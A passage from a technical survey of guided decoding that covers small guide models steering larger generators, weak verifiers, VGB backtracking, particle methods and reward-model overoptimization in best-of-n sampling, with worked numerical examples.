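Adjusting single tokens with the same log ratio did much less. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate went from 16.2% to 15.5% with Zephyr and to 16.6% with Tulu. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also ran smaller tests, in which GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters steered generators of up to 8 billion. Token adjustment worked best for making film reviews positive when the models shared a vocabulary, and block search worked best for summaries. Their explanation is that changing "hate" to "love" can make a review positive, while improving a summary requires changes to longer passages.

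### GenARM at 70 billion parameters, and unseen generators

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM, their guide that scores each token, in a similar setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter guide on preference data and used it to steer Tulu 2 generators with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared each guided generator with a DPO-trained version of the same generator, using AlpacaEval 2 prompts and the 7-billion-parameter model without preference training as the common opponent. The guide beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement.

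GenARM also did better than best-of-16 with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model at every generator size. So the small guide could replace most of the preference training of a model ten times its size, at least on these prompts, though the share it recovered shrank as the generator grew.

These log-probability guides were never trained on text from the large generators. Value models trained by regression or bootstrapping depend more on one generator, because V_avg averages over that generator's endings. A prefix that a small model usually finishes badly may have a high value for a larger one.

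Mudgal and colleagues trained two value models for the smallest PaLM 2 model, one to increase response length and the other to make dialogue more helpful and harmless. They then tested them, without retraining, on two larger PaLM 2 models. Block selection performed about as well as best-of-K in both tests. They also used the dialogue value model with a DPO-trained version of the original generator. At a total KL divergence of about 5 nats, choosing among eight blocks at a time with this version gave roughly the same trade-off as choosing among 32 with the original generator.

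The transfer is encouraging for a developer who replaces the generator often, but length is an easy target and the generators all came from one family. If a new generator completes most prefixes better by a similar amount, the ranking of prefixes stays the same and the old value model remains useful. The ranking can change when the new generator completes prefixes that the old one could not, as with token b above.

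### Tasks with checkable answers

Chat benchmarks are a favourable setting for a small guide because answers win partly by being clear, complete, polite and well organised, and a 7-billion-parameter model can recognise these qualities. If an answer contains a subtle error, the guide may miss it, and so may the language model that judges the test. The win rate can therefore rise without any improvement in correctness. Zhou, Liu and colleagues named tasks with definite answers as an open question for their method, and Xu and colleagues left maths and programming to future work.

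*Variation in Verification* comes closer to answering the question, because Zhou, Xu and colleagues varied the strength of both the generator and the verifier. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had each model check the answers of all 15. The 4,444 problems covered maths, factual knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before judging an answer correct or incorrect, and did not see the reference answer.

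The verifiers usually recognised correct answers, and the generator's strength made only a modest difference. But they were much worse at catching wrong answers from stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Harder problems do not explain the drop, because the comparison included only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. The weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made basic calculation errors, while the stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

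The formula from the beginning of this section shows what such a drop costs. Suppose the guide accepts 95% of correct solutions throughout:

| Generator's accuracy | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy after filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 75% | 25 |
| 80% | 68% | 92% | 12 |
| 80% | 17% | 82% | 2 |

A better generator leaves less room for improvement, which accounts for the fall from 25 to 12 points. The rest of the fall, from 12 to 2, comes from errors that are harder to detect. The guide is weaker only relative to the candidates it now judges.

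Filtering helped weak and medium generators most, and its gains shrank for the strongest. With GPT-4o as the verifier on a set of fairly easy maths problems, it reduced the gap between Gemma 2 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters from 10.3 points to 2.5. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier. The two gave similar results for strong generators, but only because neither helped much, with gains of at most about 10 points. A developer with a strong generator could save money by using the smaller verifier, or save more by not using a verifier at all.

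The verifiers rejected correct answers more often on hard problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a correct answer. In the hard group, the verifier's reasoning contained such a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections. This is a second way that being worse at a task makes a guide worse at judging it.

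On the hardest reasoning problems about short texts, the verifiers did worse than chance. The average of their success rates on correct and on wrong answers was below 50%, so they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. By the formula above, filtering with such a verifier lowers accuracy. Scaling up the verifier didn't help on these problems, and on hard maths problems accuracy levelled off at around 65%.

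Hayase and colleagues' success on GSM8K is consistent with these findings if their guide mainly changed how the generator worked through problems. A weak guide can be good at choosing a step-by-step format but poor at detecting a flaw in a finished solution, because these are different tasks.

### Similar models share blind spots

A guide's strength also depends on the kind of mistake it has to catch. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, comparing the gains when models checked their own answers, those of related models, or those of models from other families. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. A model accepted another's errors more often the more similar their solutions were.

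Training for reasoning made this pattern stronger. Qwen models became much better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers. One reason may be that they already check themselves while solving, which leaves few errors that they can detect in a second check. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in only 1 to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

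A smaller guide from another model family may therefore be better than a larger one related to the generator. Its errors have to differ from the generator's, and it has to be competent, since models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better verifiers across families.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on logic puzzles and maths. A completed Sudoku is easy to check by looking for repeated digits, even for someone who could not have solved it. Many factual questions have no such shortcut. To check a claim about the temperature at which an enzyme works best, a model needs much the same knowledge as it would to answer the question. A guide that knows less than its generator can help little on such questions unless it can look up the answer.

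### What extra computation can restore

A developer can give a weak guide more computing time by having it reason longer or judge each response repeatedly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues report that extended reasoning helped their verifiers, but that even then, errors were harder to detect when they came from stronger generators.

Repeating the guide's verdict helps only if the verdicts can vary. Suppose a solution must be accepted 16 times in a row by the guide that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 83% of wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, a wrong solution would pass with probability 0.83¹⁶, or 5%, and a correct one with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. With an 80% accurate generator, 97% of the solutions that pass would be correct, compared with 82% for a single verdict. If instead the guide overlooks the same missing case every time, 16 verdicts give no more protection than one.

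Real verifiers lie between these extremes. Repeated assessments worked well for Shao and colleagues, but their verifier was no weaker than the generator. Splitting a question into smaller ones, as in *FineVerify*, is more likely to help a weak guide than repetition, because the guide can judge the smaller questions even when it cannot judge the original.

Another option is to send doubtful cases to a stronger verifier. In the framework of *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, the system accepts each response, rejects it, or sends it to the stronger verifier. Suppose using that verifier carries a penalty of 1, and wrongly accepting or rejecting a response carries a penalty of 5. If a calibrated guide scores a response at 0.9, accepting it has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the system should accept it without the extra check. At 0.5, accepting and rejecting both have an expected penalty of 2.5,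 so the extra check is worthwhile. With these penalties, the stronger verifier handles responses that score between 0.2 and 0.8.

Using the strong verifier only when the guide is unsure saves money if most of the guide's scores are close to 0 or 1, but it relies on those scores being calibrated. A strong generator's errors can be polished enough to earn high scores. If a flawed proof gets 0.95, the program accepts it without sending it to the strong verifier. The developer therefore has to measure calibration on the current generator's responses, and measure it again after upgrading the generator.

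### Training on a weak model's judgements

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model can also teach a strong one by labeling examples or scoring responses. Training on these labels or scores updates the strong model's weights. The strong model may then outperform the weak one, an effect that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. Zhou, Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both describe their guided decoding as an instance of this effect, but training and guided decoding handle the weak model's errors differently.

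Suppose a weak model labels 10,000 solutions as correct or incorrect and gets 20% of the labels wrong at random. A strong model that is already capable in the subject can be trained on these labels and learn the rule that fits most of them, which is the true one. The random errors have no pattern to learn, so the trained model can be right far more than 80% of the time. If a guide makes the same random errors during decoding, they don't average out across examples, because each judgment directly affects the response being generated.

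In guided decoding, the generator's probabilities provide some protection against the guide's errors. Suppose the generator gives a correct step a probability of 0.9 and a flawed one 0.1, and the guide wrongly favours the flawed step by a factor of three. Guidance then lowers the probability of the correct step only to 0.75. Best-of-n offers less protection against a consistent error. With four draws, the flawed step appears at least once 34% of the time, and a guide that always scores it higher will select it whenever it appears.

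Training does not remove consistent errors either. If the weak model always approves proofs that overlook a particular case, the strong model can learn to approve them too, or to write them. Whether it does depends on which rule is easier for it to learn, the weak model's or the true one.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues used a weak signal, the GPT-2 log ratio, both to guide decoding and as the reward for training two larger models with PPO to write positive film reviews. The trained models scored higher than the small guide on a separate "gold" reward model. But GPT-2 can recognise a positive review quite well, so the test doesn't show whether the trained models would also avoid errors that the weak model makes consistently, which are the errors that make a weak guide most harmful.

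## How small errors in a guide build up over a long response

A program that guides every token of a 1,000-token answer relies on the value model 1,000 times. In October 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues used two examples, both small enough to work through by hand, to show that finished responses can drift far from the intended distribution even when each of the value model's estimates is almost right.

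### A guide that is ten per cent wrong

Suppose the generator writes only a, b and c, each with probability 1/3 at every position, and a response passes only if it contains no c. The exact rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the response will pass if the generator finishes it unguided. With k tokens still to write and no c so far, that chance is (2/3)ᵏ, whether the last token was a or b. An accurate guide therefore rules out c and leaves a and b equally likely.

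Suppose the guide overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. The probability of writing *a* becomes (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). With ε = 0.1, that is 1.1/2.1, or 0.524 instead of 0.5.

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the random variation in their number grows only with its square root:

| Tokens | Expected a's, accurate guide | Expected a's, faulty guide | Standard deviation | Shift in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
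|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. At 1,000 tokens, for example, a response contains at least 512 a's about 23% of the time with the accurate guide and 78% of the time with the faulty one.

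All these responses still avoid c, so the error changes the mix of responses but not the pass rate. If a and b were two ways of phrasing a sentence, a preference too slight to notice in any one sentence would make most long texts use one phrasing noticeably more than the other.

### A guide that is one token late

In the second example, the generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The guidance strength equals the number of tokens, so each extra 1 multiplies a response's weight by e. Under the exact rule, the generator writes 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

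Suppose the guide gives each prefix the value that was correct before its last token was added. Its multipliers are wrong by at most a factor of 1.9. But the two candidates for the next token follow the same text, so they get the same score, and rescaling cancels it. The generator writes the token 1 with probability 1/2, as it would with no guide.

A real guide can be late in the same way. It might not score "learn some basic manners" as rude until "manners" appears, and by then every continuation contains the insult.

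### Why the errors do not cancel

Write m(s) for the guide's multiplier at prefix s, its estimate of exp(λV_soft(s)) or, for a pass-or-fail requirement, of the chance of passing. Let A(s) be the average multiplier one token later:

A(s) = Σ_z π0(z | s) · m(sz)

Token guidance writes z with probability π0(z | s) · m(sz) / A(s). Multiplying these probabilities along a response y of T tokens and regrouping the factors gives

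P(y) = π0(y) · [m(y) / A(s₀)] · Π_t [m(s_t) / A(s_t)]

where s₀ is the prompt, s_t is the prefix after t tokens, and the product runs from t = 1 to T − 1. With correct values, m(s) always equals A(s), so the product is 1 and the result is the reweighted distribution. In the first example, the ratio m/A is 1.1/1.05 = 1.048 after an a and 1/1.05 = 0.952 after a b. A response with many a's therefore collects a surplus factor at almost every step.

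How fast the total error can grow depends on what one assumes about the individual errors. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound proportional to the square root of the summed squared errors, so quadrupling the number of equally inaccurate steps doubles the bound. The error in the first example grows at the same rate, but the paper's bound also contains a factor that rises exponentially with the guidance strength.

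In *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the bound grows linearly with the number of guided steps. At each step, the method completes every candidate several times and averages the exponentiated rewards of the completions, rather than using a trained value model. Li and colleagues caution that the bound doesn't justify guiding only once, because it assumes equal errors at every step, and real errors may differ.

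### The cost of waiting for complete responses

A program could avoid intermediate estimates by scoring only complete responses. It would draw a response, accept it with probability proportional to exp(λr), and otherwise draw again. If the reward r is correct, this samples exactly from the reweighted distribution.

Rejecting whole responses can take too many draws to be practical. In the first example, a response of T tokens passes with probability (2/3)ᵀ, so a 20-token response takes about 3,300 attempts on average and a 100-token response about 4 × 10¹⁷. Rejecting single tokens takes an average of only 1.5 draws per position, or 150 for the 100-token response. Rohatgi and colleagues describe this difference in terms of coverage, noting that the generator can cover every good next token well and still give complete good responses an exponentially small probability.

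### Erasing tokens

Their remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), keeps the short steps but allows the program to undo them. It treats the possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty response at the root and the complete responses at the tips of the branches. Generation becomes a random walk on this tree:

1. Start with the empty response.
2. At prefix s, give the move "erase the last token" a weight of m(s), and give each move "add z" a weight of π0(z | s) · m(sz).
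3. Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and draw one move at random.
4. Repeat from the new prefix.

The version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse also stays where it is half the time. After a fixed number of steps, it outputs its position, or starts again if that position is not a complete response.

With an accurate guide, the walk goes back as often as it goes forward. With the faulty guide in the first example, the weights at a prefix ending in a are proportional to 1.10 for erasing that a, 0.55 for adding another a and 0.50 for adding b. The walk therefore erases a final a 51.2% of the time and a final b 48.8% of the time. It still adds too many a's, but erasing them more often removes the surplus.

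Backtracking also makes the late guide useful, because a guide that comes too late to help choose a token can still help decide, one step later, whether to keep it. The walk goes back with probability 0.41 after a 1 and 0.65 after a 0.

Multiplying each move's weight by the generator's probability of reaching the prefix where the move starts shows why the corrections balance exactly. Adding z to s then has weight π0(sz) · m(sz), and so does erasing it. In the long run, the walk makes each addition as often as it undoes it, and it visits each prefix in proportion to the total of these weights over the moves available there. A complete response has only one such move, erasing its last token, so the walk visits it in proportion to π0(y) · m(y). If m(y) is the correct exp(λr(y)), complete responses appear in the proportions of the reweighted distribution, even if the guide misjudged the prefixes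 leading to them.

The construction generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They used it to sample a problem's solutions nearly uniformly from approximate counts of those solutions, without letting the counting errors build up.

### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem requires correct scores for complete responses and a guide whose multiplier is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth at every prefix. The walk then comes as close as desired to the reweighted distribution in a number of steps that grows with T² and (1 + ε)⁴. A worse guide therefore increases the number of steps needed without making the result less accurate. Restarting after incomplete responses raises the total to about T³, but making the walk stay longer at complete responses brings it back to T².

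Accuracy within a factor is hard to achieve. Training by squared error barely penalises a guide that gives an opening one chance in 1,000 of success when the true chance is one in 100,000. Rohatgi and colleagues use a task in which only one string of T binary digits is correct to show how much such an error can matter. Their guide returns 0 for the first half of the string and the exact value afterwards. For T = 100, its absolute error never exceeds 10⁻¹⁵, yet any method would need on the order of 10¹⁵ queries to find the answer.

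A second theorem does not require exact final scores, and the guide needs to be accurate only on average over responses from the target distribution. Its weaker guarantee is that, with high probability, VGB makes a typical good response less likely than it should be by at most a factor proportional to T. The constants are large, so for 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and a 10% failure probability, this factor can be as high as about 58,000. This is far better than an exponential loss, but too weak to assure quality in practice.

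If the reward model itself overrates some complete responses, backtracking samples faithfully from the wrong target.

### Experiments with brackets and code

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on Dyck strings, sequences in which every bracket closes in the right order. They trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, and then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which was unlike its training data. A value model learned from 10,000 of the generator's completions. These are the results for 3,000 completions per method, with no correct final scores to help:

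| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each 8-token block | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Backtracking raised accuracy from 58% to 93% with the same guide, but took 23 times as many steps. If only accuracy mattered, picking the best of eight tokens would be the better choice and would take less compute, but that method kept returning the same 18 answers. The momentum version of backtracking makes the walk less likely to reverse direction and took a fifth as many steps.

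Token guidance most often made its first mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of the 17 tokens, and the guide's average estimate dropped soon afterwards. This resembles the late guide in the second example. The information needed to correct the mistake was available well before the end, but a program that only moves forward could not go back and use it.

Another test used 12 unusual openings and correct final scores to measure how well each method reproduced the correct distribution of bracket positions. VGB had a lower error than token guidance on all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39, while the momentum version was no better than token guidance. VGB averaged 416 steps, while drawing complete responses until one passed took 604. Drawing complete responses has no distributional error, so there is little reason to backtrack for answers this short. The argument for VGB applies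 to longer responses, where the number of steps needed to draw complete responses until one passes can grow exponentially.

The results were more modest in Python, where Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a valid test for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB and token guidance both used a correct final check, so they were compared only on the variety of their valid tests. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of list lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, a difference of about two standard errors. The share of distinct tests was 37.4% with VGB and 37.0% with token guidance. Token guidance matched the distribution of data types slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

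In another test, the same model had to write a sentence without the letter "e". Forward-only generation produced "hamburgars", presumably because the model had already written most of "hamburgers" when the ban took effect. GPT-4o-mini rated the texts from VGB as more coherent across a broad range of settings. This test needed only a rough guess at how often the generator breaks the rule per token, not a trained value model.

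The experimental program stopped at the first complete response, which saves time but can bias the distribution. Its steps also have to run one after another, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly require more computation. In one exception, a synthetic task designed to delay the guide's judgement, VGB found correct answers in less wall-clock time than token guidance.

### Guides with consistent values

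The errors also stop multiplying if m(s) = A(s) at every prefix, because each ratio in the product is then 1. Such a guide is the exact value function of some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error of plain token guidance with such a guide does not grow with length. For instance, if the guide's multipliers for complete responses are within 10% of the correct ones, the probability of every response, whatever its length, is within a factor of 1.21 of its target.

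Training a value model by regression does not ensure that it is consistent, but a ratio of language-model probabilities can be. One example is m(s) = π_tuned(s)/π0(s), where π0 is the generator and π_tuned is a tuned model that started as a copy of it. Averaging m(sz) over the generator's next tokens z gives exactly m(s), because the tuned model's next-token probabilities sum to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in earlier work, log ratios adjusted single tokens better than trained value models did.

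Autoregressive reward models such as GenARM have only part of this protection. Their multipliers are also products of token probabilities, but averaging them over the generator's next tokens does not generally give the previous value. In the earlier example where GenARM favoured token b too strongly, its multiplier for b was 0.95, but the average over b's endings was 0.20. A pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, has a similar mismatch unless the untuned model's probabilities resemble the generator's.

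A consistent reward can still be wrong. An autoregressive score is a sum over tokens, so a systematic error of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. Training on complete responses discourages this drift at the lengths in the training data, but not necessarily at longer ones.

### Particle methods

Researchers in 2026 have turned to methods that correct errors by extending many unfinished responses in parallel. Sequential Monte Carlo, a technique long used in statistics and robotics, keeps N prefixes, called particles. The generator extends each by one token, and the program gives each a weight of m(sz)/m(s). It then draws N new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. If four particles have weights of 0.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 2.0, the last gets two copies on average and the first usually disappears.

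Dividing by m(s) makes the errors temporary. A particle that gains 10% because it ends in an a that the guide overrates loses that 10% at the next step, when the inflated value moves to the denominator. With the late guide, one step after adding a 1, a particle gets a weight of 1.46, while a particle that added a 0 gets 0.54.

Beam search also keeps several prefixes, but it always keeps those with the highest scores, which can fail even when every value is correct. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example, shown here for 20 binary tokens. A response that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 0.002. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.001. A beam search with up to 512 prefixes drops every response that starts with 0, so it earns 0.002. Sampling responses in proportion to their reward earns more than 0.33 on average.

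Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the particle method's distance from the target is at most

√(T² · C · (D + 1) / N)

C is the largest factor by which the exact rule raises any token's probability, and D measures the guide's average error over good responses. For 100 tokens in the first example, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes about 1.5 million particles. The number actually needed is probably much lower, but it must grow somewhat with length. Even with a perfect guide, the standard method needs on the order of √T particles, because the generator proposes tokens without guidance. A variant that also uses the guide to accept or reject each proposed token needs only one particle when the guide is perfect. The main advantage of using particles over VGB is speed, because particles advance together in T rounds, whereas VGB takes about T² steps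 in sequence.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, identify the Bellman error, the mismatch between a prefix's value and the average value one step later, as the quantity that determines whether particle methods are computationally practical. If this error is at most about 1/T for a response of T steps, the compute required grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially. Errors multiply across steps, so a factor of 1.1 per step grows to about 10⁴¹ over 1,000 steps, while a factor of 1.001 grows to only 2.7. The result also favours training methods that compare neighbouring prefixes, such as bootstrapping, because regression on the final reward does not directly target the Bellman error.

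Repeated copying leaves many particles with the same opening. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) counters this by proposing changes to the copied text and using the target distribution to accept or reject them. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses particles to guide small language models toward a required grammatical construction. It allows hand-designed prefix scores, such as a bonus for words typical of the construction, because they reduce random variation without changing the final target.

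The theory predicts more on some tasks than on others. In a test where Golowich and colleagues could calculate the true values, less accurate guides led to larger sampling errors, as expected. They then tested the particle method on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 32 particles, a guide of 7 billion parameters and a much smaller generator. It was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. But on ten problems that they examined more closely, exaggerating the differences between the guide's scores often raised accuracy while making the guide worse by the theory's measure. They suspect that the sharper scores removed wrong partial solutions more effectively but also removed some correct ones. Losing some correct ones matters little on a maths problem, since one correct solution is enough.

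## Why heavier reliance on an imperfect guide can lower quality

Backtracking and particle methods can correct a guide's mistakes about unfinished responses, but they still rely on its scores for complete ones. If some of those scores are wrong, a more thorough search can return worse answers. Researchers call this overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It is easiest to study in best-of-n, where n alone determines how thorough the search is.

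### One overrated response in a thousand

Suppose one in 1,000 of the generator's notes to the neighbour is bad but gets the guide's highest score. It might be full of courteous phrases and never mention the noise. Best-of-n returns such a note whenever one is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

To see the effect on quality, suppose the bad note has a true reward of 0, the true rewards of the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the guide ranks those others perfectly. Best-of-n then earns an average true reward of 0.999ⁿ · n/(n + 1):

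| n | Chance of returning the bad note | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at n = 31. From about n = 700, best-of-n does worse than a single random draw, even though the average score is still rising.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem, because this guide picks the better of two random notes 99.8% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If two guides rank responses equally well except among the top share δ, their average true rewards under best-of-n can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the reward. A flaw in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until n approaches 1,000, so a test with 32 draws is weak evidence about what will happen with 1,000.

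### Noise that slows improvement and errors that reverse it

Most scoring errors are less selective than this. Suppose every score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The highest score is then due partly to quality and partly to luck. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

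When the noise in the guide's scores has the same variance as the true reward, on average half of any lead in score reflects a higher true reward. The highest-scoring of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws then has an average true reward 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for a perfect guide. The noise reduces the gain by 29% regardless of the number of draws, but more draws still increase the expected true reward.

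Whether errors merely slow the improvement or reverse it depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half the responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. To reach the same score, a bad response needs an error one point larger than a good response does. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, that extra point becomes less and less likely as the score rises. If they follow a Laplace distribution of scale 1, whose tails shrink exponentially, the extra point makes a high score less likely by the same factor, e, however high the score is. If they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the extra point hardly matters at very high scores. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is good:

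| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Drawing more responses raises the winning score, so it moves best-of-n down the table. Gui and colleagues prove the same three outcomes for any bounded true reward, as long as the errors are independent of it. Quality approaches the best possible with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the unguided generator's average with heavy-tailed errors.

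The return can be slow. In simulations with up to 512 draws, quality fell for Student's t distributions with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tails are only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

Even normal errors can reverse the improvement if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). For small n the means matter most, and for large n the standard deviations do. Setting the two maxima equal gives the n at which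 wrong answers catch up:

n* ≈ exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²)]

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0. Wrong answers catch up at about n = 7 if their standard deviation is 1.5, and at about n = 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula gives only a rough scale, since it uses an approximation for large n and ignores how common correct answers are. But it shows that a small difference in spread can determine whether the decline begins within a budget that a developer would consider.

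### The shape of the curve

One formula covers all these cases. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses that outscore a share u of the generator's output. As shown earlier, the winner's rank in best-of-n has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward is

∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At n = 64, 47% of the winners come from the top 1% of ranks. A guide's accuracy further down the ranking hardly matters by then.

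Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that, as n grows, the average true reward changes direction at most as many times as Q does. Extra draws can therefore lower the average true reward only if, somewhere in the ranking, responses with higher scores are worse on average.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the average can have only one turning point whatever the true reward, but this needs an extra condition. A counterexample is Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, for which the average is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100). It rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 30, and then climbs to 0.92 at n = 1,000. Experiments typically show a single rise and fall, but this pattern is not guaranteed.

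### How often real reward models fail this way

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, responses in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than the average response. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the second draw onward, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. The smallest of these three losses came from a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

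In this data, ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure of the top ranks at predicting where limiting n would help. The overrated note above is therefore an extreme case. A guide that misranks the top candidates often ranks the others poorly too, and an accuracy test can then detect the problem.

Small changes to the guide's input can also affect whether quality declines. Gui and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a set of competition maths questions, with 256 answers per problem. Its results were best at n = 64 and showed no clear decline afterwards. When the model received the answers without the questions, its results peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. Hiding the questions but keeping the usual chat format removed the clear decline. The decline may therefore have come more from the change of format than from the missing questions.

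Yano and colleagues used much larger samples, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, and scored them with six reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. By their analysis, that combination makes results improve at first and then decline with more samples. This is consistent with the rarity of declines in the other data, because 32 draws may be far too few to reach n*.

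The choice of guide can matter more than the number of draws. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per question from Mistral-7B and selected among them with four reward models. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single draw:

| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +22% | +47% |
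| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +58% | +133% |
| Armo-RM, based on an 8-billion model | +64% | +102% |

With the weakest guide, 8,192 draws produced worse answers than a single draw did. With the other three guides, the same procedure improved the answers a great deal, and any decline was too small to cancel the gains.

### The measurements of 2022

Systematic measurements of overoptimization began with Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and used them as guides. They could then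 increase n and record both the guide's score and the gold score for the response the guide ranked highest.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the guided distribution and the generator's. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β sets how quickly the guide's errors use it up. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak.

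Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 draws. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. The decline takes so many draws because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. The values of α and β improved smoothly as guides got larger, so the peak moved higher. More training data also helped, but guides trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance.

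They attributed α and β to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the guide's score, which lowers α. Since normal noise alone could not make the gold reward fall, they attributed β mostly to responses unlike those in the guide's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the guide may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The 2026 results on heavy tails and unequal spreads add two ways for the gold reward to fall even among the generator's ordinary responses.

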